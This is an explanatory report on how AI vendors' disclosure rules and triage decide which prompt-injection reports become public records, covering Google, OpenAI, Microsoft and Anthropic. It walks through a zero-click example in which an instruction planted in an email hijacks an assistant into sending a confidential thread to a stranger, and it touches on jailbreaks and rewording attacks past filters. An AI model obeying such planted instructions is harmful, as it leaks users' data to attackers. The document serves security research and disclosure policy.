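# How AI vendors' triage of prompt-injection reports shapes the public record of exploits

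## What prompt injection is and how flaws in AI products are reported

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions and puts it where the model will read it, such as in a web page, shared document, calendar invitation or email. The term dates from 2022. Since then, companies have connected these models to mailboxes, files and web browsers, so a successful injection can now affect more than the model's answers.

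Security researchers try such attacks on commercial products and usually report what they find to the vendor, the company that makes the product, before telling anyone else. Someone at the vendor, or at a platform that handles its reports, then triages the report, which means deciding whether it is valid, how severe the flaw is and who should deal with it. An accepted report may lead to a fix, a payment and a public notice, while a rejected one may leave no public trace unless the researcher writes about it. The exploit record, meaning all public accounts of working attacks on deployed products, therefore depends on vendors' decisions as well as on what attackers can do.

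### One stream of text

An application sends a model several kinds of text at once: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the earlier conversation and any material the software has fetched. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that all of this reaches the model as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Developers tag each part with a role, such as system, user or tool, and each role should carry its own level of authority. System instructions outrank the user's. The model should use material returned by a tool, such as a web page, to inform its answer but should never follow instructions in it.

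Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field such as a search box and a badly built site runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because a model has no separate categories for data and instructions and only predicts the next token. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models inherently confusable and advises developers to limit the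 damage.

Ye and colleagues measured the confusion directly. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which tag surrounded a passage. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then put text written in the style of a user inside tool tags. The score for "user" would have been near zero if the tags had determined the role the model perceived, but in three of the models it was between 79% and 88%. The measure also predicted whether attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make a model leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

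### From a planted sentence to a tool call

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions. The model only produces text, but when that text includes a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries out the request, often with the user's permissions. A planted instruction can therefore cause an action by changing what the model writes.

An email assistant might have one tool that reads the inbox and another that sends messages. A stranger sends the user an email that contains, among ordinary text, an instruction telling the assistant to send the stranger a confidential thread. When the user asks for a summary of new mail, the software fetches the messages and adds them to the text the model reads. If the model treats the stranger's instruction as the user's, it writes a request to send the thread, and the software carries out the request.

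The attack here enters through an incoming email, which anyone who knows the address can send. The attacker hijacks the call to the sending tool to exfiltrate the victim's data, moving it to where the attacker can read it. Researchers call such an attack zero-click because the victim does not need to take any specific action, such as clicking a link.

The assistant also has all three properties of what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In a talk covered in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), the security researcher Ariel Fogel called the trifecta a helpful heuristic but warned that attacks have worked with only two of the three. David C favours a stricter rule, which came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while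 a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger cannot send mail from the user's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's mail should not be able to either. This rule would stop the attack above, but it would also stop the assistant from answering strangers on the user's behalf, which is presumably why some customers bought it.

Prompt injection does not always work, and may not work often. In June 2026 Willison described a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an AI assistant by sending it email. All of the attempts failed. Willison credits the AI companies' training for much of this, but still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

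### Injections and jailbreaks

The email attack is an indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in content the model reads. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the chat, perhaps to make a shop's support bot abandon its task or disclose its system prompt. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) calls these two outcomes goal hijacking and prompt leakage. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to break its own content rules, usually in that user's own session.

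People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that he kept seeing it used for jailbreaking. By his definition, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application to join trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from someone else. But two standard catalogues of AI attacks, OWASP's Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking under prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only when the user's text impersonates a more privileged role.

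How a vendor treats a report depends largely on who the attack harms. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot gets forbidden text in their own session, while someone who injects instructions into an email assistant takes something from another person. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that policies that mention these attacks accept prompt injection much more often than jailbreaks. Google rejects jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. Direct injection is harder to classify because the attacker is also the user, but the leaked secret may belong to the developer.

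### The ordinary life of a flaw report

Software companies have decades of practice with reports from outsiders. The usual arrangement is coordinated disclosure: the researcher reports privately first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The reasoning, in CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, is that a public warning without a remedy can hand attackers an advantage for as long as the flaw stays open. (CERT/CC is a centre that coordinates such disclosures.)

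The researcher first describes the flaw in enough detail for a stranger to reproduce it. Many researchers submit the report to a bug bounty programme, a vendor's standing offer to pay for reports that meet its published rules. The vendor then triages the report. CERT/CC warns that some reports give too little detail, which makes the problem hard or impossible to reproduce, and that others describe something the vendor already knows. Because engineers' time is limited, the vendor queues valid reports, and a severity rating helps determine each report's place in the queue and often the size of the payment. Engineers prepare a fix, the researcher confirms that it works, the vendor publishes an advisory and customers install the new version.

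The advisory often carries a CVE, a public identifier for one vulnerability, assigned under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first chance to assign one to the authorised organisation with the most appropriate scope, which in many cases is the vendor. If the flaw is already public and this organisation declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a body higher up the programme must decide. If the flaw is still private and the organisation finds no vulnerability, the researcher has to open a dispute. Speakers at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July stressed that a CVE does not show which flaw to fix first. Participants also described duplicates, false positives and poor-quality AI-written reports, which take up triage time.

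Prompt-injection flaws can go through this process. The *Common Weakness Enumeration* page of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists one in GitLab, a software development platform. A researcher reported it through GitLab's bounty programme, and it received a CVE with precise version ranges; on the 17.8 line, for example, the fix came in 17.8.2. However, the entry marks the links to the technical report and GitLab's own ticket as requiring permission. In November 2026, CIRCL counted 29 vulnerabilities in the category created for prompt injection. This is a minimum, because a CVE record can put a prompt-injection flaw in another category.

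### Where prompt injection fits badly

AI flaws are hard to triage partly because triagers expect a flaw to be either present or absent, while language models give different outputs on different runs. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, attributes much of the difficulty to the lack of distinct "exploited" and "non-exploited" states. If an injection works in one run out of ten and the runs are independent, a triager who tries it ten times has a 35% chance of seeing nothing (0.9^10) and may, in good faith, close the report as impossible to reproduce. Piao and colleagues found that several vendors exclude AI flaws for this reason.

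Prompt-injection flaws are also hard to count. Two researchers who find the same faulty line of code have found one flaw, but endless wordings can exploit a single weakness in a model. For this reason, David C distrusts filters that look for known bad phrases. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, a planted command succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on all but one of the models, and in 56–70% once they changed the text around it. The CVE Program tells its assigners to give separate identifiers to flaws that engineers can fix independently, and a single identifier when in doubt. It also says that getting past an inherently imperfect detector should not normally count as a vulnerability. Under these rules, a researcher who rewords a blocked injection and gets it through may have found nothing new, even though the attack works again.

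The CVE Program asks for fixed version numbers, but the vendor of a hosted assistant can address a flaw by retraining the model or adding a filter on its own servers, which leaves customers with nothing to install. The program's rules forbid assigners from refusing a CVE solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. However, they recommend disclosure mainly when a flaw could cause significant harm or when someone other than the vendor must act, and the second reason doesn't apply when the vendor makes the repair on its own servers.

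*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) observes that many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, so companies patch particular exploits and add layers of defence. Willison describes two flaws from July 2026, one that was fixed and one that was not fully fixed. In the first, a hostile website could obtain a Claude user's name, city and employer until Anthropic barred Claude's browsing tool from following links inside pages it had fetched. Because the rule is enforced in code, an attacker cannot get around it by rewording a prompt. In the second, Microsoft had 144 days to deal with hidden instructions that spread from one Word document to the next through its Copilot assistant, but at the end of that period no mitigation covered the whole class of attack.

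Vendors also disagree with researchers about whether there is a flaw at all. The email assistant read a message and sent a message, and its maker built it to do both. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability partly as a condition that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy, so the answer depends on the policy, which the vendor usually wrote. Piao and colleagues quote the travel company Skyscanner, which describes some reported issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". They also set out the opposing view that a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. That view seems plainly right for the email example, since the user never agreed to send the thread. It helps less when the leaked data is trivial, or when the user clicked "approve" before the message went out. In October 2025 a working group presented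 the CVE Board (2025) with a draft playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should receive a CVE, so the question was still open three years after the term appeared. The group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications, not the models.

### Benchmark threat models and the path of a report

Researchers also study prompt injection on benchmarks, standard tests that simulate such attacks. Each benchmark has a threat model, a statement of what the attacker controls, knows and wants. In one test by Ye and colleagues, the attacker controls the text of one web page, cannot inspect the model's internals and gets a single try. The agent can run commands on a computer that holds a file of secrets, and its task is to summarise the page. The attacker wants the file, and an attempt succeeds if the agent uploads it to a remote server. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that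 succeed. A benchmark's designers settle all these points before the first run, whereas a researcher who reports an attack to a vendor has to argue for each of them.

An attack on a real product takes a longer route to the exploit record. The reporting filter is the combined effect of the stages along that route. The first five stages below make up the route, and the sixth uses its output.

1. Written rules: the vendor publishes which products and which kinds of flaw it will consider.
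2. Triage tests: staff check whether the attack causes real harm, whether they can reproduce it and whether it is new.
3. Decision: the vendor accepts the report or closes it, as out of scope (the rules exclude it), as a known issue (the vendor says it already knew, and pays nothing) or as won't fix (it plans no change).
4. Fix: engineers block one path, redesign the feature or leave it alone.
5. Publication: the vendor issues an advisory or a CVE, the researcher writes a blog post, or neither publishes anything.
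6. Comparison: other researchers set the published attacks beside the threat models that benchmarks assume.

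## Which prompt-injection reports vendors' written rules accept

Vendors usually set out their rules in a disclosure policy, which researchers can read before they choose a target. A researcher who sees that the policy excludes prompt injection may test something else, so the policy can reduce the number of reports even if the vendor rejects none.

### How 264 vendors wrote their policies

Piao and colleagues took their 264 AI vendors from nine product categories used by the research firm Gartner, including model providers, coding assistants and platforms for building chatbots. They checked at least three sources for each vendor and found no way to report a flaw to 96 of them (36%). The other 168 had some kind of policy document, though often a thin one. About 40% of the full sample ran a bug bounty programme, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 21 vendors gave only an email address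 or similar channel.

The researchers coded these documents with two groups of labels. The first group, which builds on an earlier framework for disclosure policies, marks the parts of a policy, such as the products in scope, the ineligible flaws, the rewards and any promise not to sue security researchers who act in good faith. The second group marks which AI flaws a vendor accepts or excludes, the vendor's stated reasons, and whether it rates or pays for AI flaws separately. The researchers also reviewed older versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes by 46 vendors between 2018 and 2025.

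Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI flaws explicitly, although the share among model providers was 48%. In the policies that did, the researchers counted 140 mentions of particular kinds of flaw and noted whether the vendor put each in scope or out of scope. These are some of the counts:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a vendor's model) | 9 | 1 |
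| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

"Data access" and "authorisation" refer to someone reaching data or taking an action without permission, by any route. Piao and colleagues grouped them with other flaws that vendors define by a broken security goal, and found that vendors accepted 91% of the 32 mentions in the group. Vendors more often exclude "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking", which describe techniques rather than consequences.

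Vendors accept more reports under rules about consequences because they can write those rules without settling any argument about language models. If an email assistant forwards a confidential thread to a stranger, that is unauthorized access, just as it would be if the stranger had guessed a password. A rule about prompt injection has to cover every use of the technique, including a customer getting a shop's support bot to write poetry. A vendor that does not want reports like that must either exclude prompt injection or accept it only under certain conditions.

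Harmful output is also a consequence, but vendors exclude it more often than they accept it. Piao and colleagues therefore limit the pattern to breaches of security in the traditional sense, where someone obtains or changes something without the right to do so.

The counts are also small. If the four exclusions had been distributed at random among the 23 mentions of prompt injection and data access, all four would have applied to prompt injection about 11% of the time. The gap between 91% acceptance for broken security goals and 27% for jailbreaking is much harder to explain by chance.

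A single policy can contain both kinds of rule. For example, a vendor might list data access as in scope and prompt injection as out of scope. A report of the stolen email thread would then fit both rules, and the triager would have to choose between them unless the vendor had written down which takes precedence.

### Reasons for exclusion, and silence

Many vendors give reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said such flaws are not reproducible. Four considered the risk low. GitHub accepts the risk "as a security/usability trade-off". Two said they could not patch the flaw. These counts cover AI flaws of every kind, so they do not show how many vendors would apply each reason to prompt injection.

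If a vendor rejects a report for lack of impact, the researcher can come back with a better demonstration. That may not help if the vendor says the model is supposed to behave that way or that nobody can patch the flaw, however much data the attack steals. Among the vendors most welcoming to AI reports, five make exceptions to their exclusions for demonstrable harm, and four for flaws that researchers can reproduce or support with a strong proof of concept.

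Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 vendors into three profiles. They classed 46 as proactive because these vendors stated how they handled AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encouraged such reports and explained what qualified. Another 29 just added AI to their existing lists, and eight, including OpenAI at the time, sent AI issues to a separate channel that paid nothing. The largest profile consisted of 115 vendors whose rules did not mention AI. The researchers classed the remaining 103 as restrictive, though 96 of these had no reporting channel for any kind of flaw and only seven, such as Tripadvisor, refused AI reports outright.

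A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had a policy like this, yet it patched a prompt-injection flaw that let an attacker run code through its agent. Forty-nine of the vendors with these policies take reports through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bounty programmes for other companies and have added categories for language-model flaws to their submission forms. A researcher can therefore file a report there under prompt injection without knowing whether the vendor will accept it.

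The study therefore measures vendors' written rules, and their triagers may be more generous or stricter than those rules. It could not cover the scope of ten vendors' private programmes, which only invited researchers can see, or vendors' internal testing. At least one date in its history also looks wrong. The paper dates a note on prompt injection by Asana, the project-management software company, to 2020 (March in one passage, June in another), but the term dates from 2022. Asana may have edited an old page without changing its date.

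The study's record of policy changes ends in August 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already had different views of prompt injection, and all three have changed their programmes since then.

### Google: from prompt attacks to rogue actions

In October 2023, Google published criteria for reports of AI flaws (Google, 2023). It accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets. It also accepted injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect users. Extracting a system prompt counted only if the prompt contained sensitive information. Google excluded jailbreaks in the user's own session, harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible, and issues it already knew about.

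These criteria named prompt injection, but whether a report qualified depended on the attack's consequences, and neither line on prompt injection mentioned theft. An injection that quietly copies someone's mail to an attacker may change nothing in the account, so it could fall outside both lines. A researcher could still report such an attack under a general clause, through which Google accepted any flaw that clearly met its ordinary standards for a security or abuse issue.

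In the first year of Google's AI bug bounties, researchers sent the company more than 140 reports about its generative AI products, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that across all Google's bounty programmes. That figure does not separate prompt injection from other AI flaws. Google paid a little over $50,000 for the AI reports.

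Google placed its AI criteria in a programme for abuse risks, meaning features that people can misuse. A March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguishes abuse risks, which are often inherent to features that Google should keep but protect, from security vulnerabilities, which need a fix. This distinction suits fake reviews on Google Maps, one of Google's examples, better than it suits the theft of a user's emails.

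The reward under these rules depended on impact and probability. Google paid up to $13,337 if both were high and $1,337 if both were medium. If both were low, the researcher got only credit in its hall of fame. In judging probability, Google considered what the attacker needed beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and how likely the victim was to notice. A zero-click injection from an ordinary email ought to have scored well on both.

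In October 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced Google's separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which brought abuse and security issues under a single set of rules. Google asked researchers to report concerns about a model's content through each product's feedback function, which records the context and model version that its safety teams need.

Press accounts appear to conflict on whether Google's AI bug bounty covered prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* both reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were out of scope. But OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* relays examples from Google's list of qualifying flaws, including two prompt injections. One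 is an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

The accounts are consistent if the exclusion covers only problems with content. Google told researchers that a bounty programme was the wrong format for "content-related issues", and SecurityWeek lists prompt injection among them. In effect, Google excludes direct injection that stays in the attacker's own session, such as typing an instruction into Gemini and getting a strange answer. It accepts indirect injection, such as planting an instruction that makes Gemini act against another user, when the result is an unauthorised action or a data leak. Google classes these results as rogue actions and data exfiltration, and pays for reports of both. A researcher who relied on the press reports could easily have concluded that Google accepted neither kind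 of injection.

Google's rewards depend on the harm an attack does and the product it affects. In flagship products such as Search, Gemini and Gmail, Google offers up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data and up to $15,000 for one that exfiltrates sensitive data. In its standard tier, which includes the developer tool AI Studio, either kind of attack can earn up to $15,000. Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise a payment to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000* puts the cap for context manipulation at $5,000. If that is right, an injection that leaves lasting instructions in a victim's assistant earns much less unless the researcher shows that it can steal or change something.

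Google paid much of its reward money for AI flaws outside its open programme. Kotsovinos and Flynn put its AI rewards up to October 2025 at more than $430,000. Google paid more than $400,000 for just over 70 reports at one invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. If the first total includes those payments, nearly all of it came from that event. Google revised its bounties again in 2026, but the changes SecurityWeek described were for other products, mainly the Chrome browser.

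### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI used to exclude model issues from its bug bounty. Piao and colleagues quote its reason: "they are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Researchers could still report such issues through a separate channel, without a reward.

This is a fair description of models but a weak reason to reject a report of email theft. OpenAI also makes the product around the model, and it can stop an agent from sending mail or require the user's approval first. Either change could block the attack without fixing the model.

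OpenAI (2026) changed its position on 25 March with a public Safety Bug Bounty. The programme covers what OpenAI calls third-party prompt injection, where an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak the victim's sensitive information, provided the attack works at least half the time. Covered products include OpenAI's browser and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI will also consider other potentially harmful actions by its agents if the researcher can show plausible and material harm.

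The description leaves out some injections that users would probably object to. For example, hidden text on a web page might make an assistant summarise the page falsely. The user is misinformed, but the agent has taken no harmful action and leaked nothing. A researcher would have to show what the false summary led to, and even then OpenAI would have to be willing to consider the case individually.

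For flaws outside its list, OpenAI requires a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This revives part of the old objection, because OpenAI may still reject a report that shows harm if the researcher can't suggest a discrete fix. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

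OpenAI has also avoided deciding whether prompt injection is a security vulnerability. It created the Safety Bug Bounty for issues that pose real risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability", and kept its existing Security Bug Bounty. The two programmes' teams triage reports together and can move them from one programme to the other. OpenAI can therefore reward a researcher for reporting a prompt injection without agreeing that it is a vulnerability. That may be a sensible way to get attacks reported, but it leaves open whether OpenAI would consider the same flaw for a CVE.

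Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. OpenAI requires anyone who tests these connections to comply with the third parties' terms. An attack that passes through another company's service may therefore fall within OpenAI's scope but still be off limits if that company's terms forbid it.

### Microsoft: wider awards and broad exclusions

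Microsoft launched its AI bounty in October 2023. According to Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities*, the programme focused on three kinds of flaw specific to AI: inference manipulation, model manipulation and inferential information disclosure. Roughly, the first means steering a model's answers, the second means tampering with the model itself, and the third means deducing private information from its output.

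In early 2025 Microsoft expanded the list to 14 kinds of flaw, mostly by adding familiar web security flaws such as SQL injection. That February it also began offering up to $5,000 for moderate-severity flaws and extended the programme to Copilot on WhatsApp and Telegram (Microsoft, *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program*, 2025). By August Microsoft (2025) had added an AI award category to its bounty for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, two families of business software. In September it dropped model manipulation from the Copilot awards.

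The award table in Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, as it stood in May 2026, has no row for prompt injection. A hijacked assistant could fit several of the rows it does have. These are the listed awards for a high-quality report:

| Kind of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| SQL and command injection | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
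| Improper access control | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

Inference manipulation is the category closest in name to prompt injection, and it pays the least. A researcher can argue that an injection counts as information disclosure if it exposes a user's data, or as code injection if it runs the attacker's code on a machine. Microsoft pays only the highest award a report qualifies for, so researchers have a financial reason to carry an injection through to its worst consequence and to describe it by that consequence in the report. Severity matters just as much, because Microsoft classifies it separately and pays nothing for a low-severity flaw in any category.

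Microsoft's list of submissions that typically earn no award includes prompt injections that "do not have a security impact on users other than the attacker". As with Google, a person who manipulates their own chat session gets nothing, but an attack on someone else can qualify. Microsoft also excludes attacks that only reveal the system prompt, with no exception like Google's for prompts that contain sensitive information.

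Another, potentially much broader exclusion covers "vulnerability patterns or categories" for which Microsoft is investigating broad mitigations. Prompt injection is an obvious candidate because it has no complete fix. Read literally, the clause would let Microsoft deny an award for almost any injection while that work continues. Microsoft promises to review every submission individually, so the clause gives it discretion rather than imposing a ban, but researchers cannot tell from the rules when Microsoft will use it.

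Microsoft also tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. If a researcher traced a Copilot hijack to the underlying model, Microsoft could have referred them to OpenAI, whose old bounty rules excluded model issues. OpenAI's new programme does not clearly accept such reports either, because it covers hijacked OpenAI products and Copilot is a Microsoft product.

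The Copilot programme covers the consumer assistant, which researchers must test from a personal account. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, can read an organisation's email and documents, so a successful injection there may expose much more. Microsoft ran a dedicated bounty for the workplace version from 17 February to 18 March 2026, but only for participants in a live hacking event called Zero Day Quest. Other researchers had to rely on Microsoft's other programmes. The bounty paid nothing for moderate flaws and excluded insecurely designed agents that users had built themselves. Its highest listed award for information disclosure was $8,000, compared with $12,000 for the consumer assistant.

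Microsoft has explicitly asked for prompt-injection reports at least once. During a live hacking event, it offered to double the Copilot award for injections that exfiltrated a user's data without any user interaction, which is nearly the definition of a zero-click attack. The offer applied only to flaws of important or critical severity and ended with the event. It was much clearer than Microsoft's permanent rules about which reports qualify.

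Microsoft has since widened its bounties further with a policy called "In Scope by Default." According to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*, Microsoft will pay for any critical flaw that affects its online services, even in third-party or open-source code, if no other bounty covers it. An injection in an unlisted product could now qualify, but only if Microsoft rates it critical. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* partly credits the policy for a rise in Microsoft's annual awards from $17 million to more than $20 million.

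### Anthropic's separate treatment of models and systems

Until May 2026 Anthropic accepted security reports on HackerOne under a public disclosure policy, separate from its paid programme for model safety. The policy did not mention prompt injection. It covered technical flaws in Anthropic's websites and applications, such as SQL injection and privilege escalation, and excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and "content issues with model prompts and responses". It listed an email address for reporting jailbreaks and other safety concerns.

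Under Anthropic's policy, a triager could judge an indirect injection against Claude by its technique and exclude it as adversarial testing of a model, or judge it by its consequence and accept it as a way for an outsider to gain a user's privileges. The policy had no rule for choosing between these readings and left exclusions to Anthropic's discretion.

The policy also asked researchers to keep a flaw confidential until Anthropic gave written notice. Anthropic said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. The policy set no deadline after which researchers could publish without that notice.

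On 7 May 2026 Anthropic closed this channel to new reports and sent researchers to a public bug bounty. Its notice contains no rule on prompt injection. Anthropic promised to keep triaging reports already in the old channel as before, so the old policy still mattered for a time to researchers with pending reports.

Anthropic has been much more explicit about jailbreaks, and has paid for them. An early invitation-only programme offered up to $15,000, according to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. In 2025 Anthropic raised the maximum to $25,000 for tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The company wanted universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get forbidden answers from a model whatever the question. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a continuing search for universal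 jailbreaks that defeat the company's classifiers, the filters around its models.

Anthropic, like Google, was paying according to the possible harm, even though it offered to pay for jailbreaks and Google excludes them. Google does so partly because jailbreaks affect only the user's own session. But Anthropic built the filters in the 2025 test to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a jailbreak could lead to harm to people other than the user. In 2025 Anthropic published what it might pay for a universal jailbreak, but its public security policy did not mention indirect injection.

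## How tests of impact, reproducibility and novelty sort reports

A report that falls within a vendor's written rules still has to pass the triager's tests of impact, reproducibility and novelty. It can fail any of them even if the attack worked as the researcher described.

Vendors have practical reasons to be strict. According to Ng's *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, HackerOne received 22% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and now uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates. On 1 October Google stopped taking product-vulnerability reports in its open-source bounty programme after a surge in automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program following ‘significant rise’ in AI*. Neither case is specific to prompt injection, but invalid reports take up time that triagers could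 spend on difficult ones, as prompt-injection reports often are.

### Impact: harm to someone other than the attacker

Microsoft publishes the guidelines its triagers use to rate AI flaws. Under its definition of prompt injection, the injected instructions must cause unintended output that results in "a specific security impact". The table below shows Microsoft's ratings alongside the highest awards listed in the Copilot bounty for the matching AI categories.

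| What the attacker achieves | Severity | Highest listed award |
|---|---|---|
| Steals another user's data, or performs privileged actions on their behalf, with no user interaction | Critical | $8,000 |
| Does the same, but needs one or more clicks from the user | Important | $4,000 |
| Extracts another user's confidential input | Important | $4,000 |
| Only influences the output | None ("content-related issue") | Usually nothing |
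| Extracts the system prompt | Not in scope | Usually nothing |

The $8,000 figure is down from December 2024, when Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in the category that includes prompt injection.

Microsoft gives no severity rating to an attack that only influences the output. It assesses such cases separately, under its principles for responsible AI, and researchers can submit them through the usual portal by selecting "AI derived harm". But Microsoft's bounty program lists content-related issues among the reports that typically earn no reward. The severity guidelines describe no Moderate prompt injection, although the bounty program offers up to $1,000 for a Moderate flaw in that category. A triager might use that rating for an attack that is hard to carry out, because Microsoft also considers ease of exploitation.

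To pass the impact test, a researcher has to show that an attack could cause harm, without harming real users. Vendors require researchers to test on their own accounts, so the researcher acts as both attacker and victim. For the email assistant, they could put an invented confidential thread in one account and send the malicious message from another. If the thread arrives in the attacker's account, the researcher has demonstrated exfiltration. If the assistant only adds an odd sentence to its summary, the researcher has shown that the model followed a planted instruction, but not that an attacker could gain anything by it. In its 2026 event for the workplace Copilot, Microsoft also asked researchers how they would have expected the system to behave, which is a sensible request when the product has not crashed and the dispute is about what it should have done.

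Other vendors ask for similar evidence. OpenAI's security bounty excludes issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they have a "directly verifiable security impact" on a covered service. Under its general reward rules as of February 2025, Google judges the impact a report demonstrates and disregards potential impact. But in the same rules Google promises to consider a flaw's maximum impact, and it says it routinely pays more when a researcher has missed how serious a flaw is. These statements are hard to reconcile. Researchers who demonstrate one real consequence may get credit for a worse one, but they can't count on that credit without a demonstration.

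The line between Critical and Important is also hard to draw for attacks on assistants, because the user nearly always does something. In the email example, the user asks for a summary of new mail, but researchers would normally still call the attack zero-click because the attacker does not have to induce that request. Microsoft's guidelines mention clicks but do not cover ordinary requests to the assistant. If a triager counted the request as user interaction, the listed award would halve. Google's general rules lower a reward only when an attack needs "significant" interaction from the victim, so the email attack would probably earn the full reward.

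Most injections that people type into their own chats fail the impact test because they affect only the user's own session, an objection Google also raises against jailbreaks. Someone who tricks their assistant into deleting their own files could have deleted them by hand.

The objection does not apply to every direct injection, because it depends on who is harmed and what the session can access. If a shop's support bot can access all customers' records, an attacker could type an instruction into their own chat and receive another customer's address, harming that customer. Microsoft's guidelines allow for this by rating the extraction of another user's confidential input as Important.

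The guidelines give no reason for excluding system-prompt extraction, but a good one is that developers should not rely on the prompt staying secret, since it shares a stream of text with the user's messages. A leaked prompt may reveal to a competitor how the product works without giving anyone access to anything.

That reasoning is weaker when a developer has put a password in the prompt, the kind of case Google (2023) made an exception for. A researcher reporting to Microsoft would do better to show what the password gives access to, because unauthorised access is an ordinary security flaw. However, Microsoft's testing rules forbid researchers from accessing other people's data, which limits how fully they can demonstrate the flaw.

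Vendors have strong reasons to test reports for impact. Almost anyone can get a language model to write something strange, and a vendor that paid for every strange answer would soon receive more reports than its triagers could review. Microsoft (2025) explains that only some ways of manipulating a model's output lead to security impacts.

The test works badly for attacks that cause harm by misleading the user, and OpenAI's rules also tend to exclude these attacks. For example, a planted email could make the assistant misstate a supplier's bank details, leading the user to pay the wrong account. A triager could classify this attack as merely influencing output, although Google's 2023 provision on tools that inform decisions arguably covered it.

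Microsoft's guidelines rate altered content more severely when the attacker tampers with a model during training, and as Critical if that model shows its output directly to other users. One reason may be that many people may use a poisoned model, although many people's assistants may also read the same planted web page. The training category may be out of date, because Microsoft said it dropped the category from the Copilot awards to match its severity classification.

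### Reproducibility: how often an attack has to work

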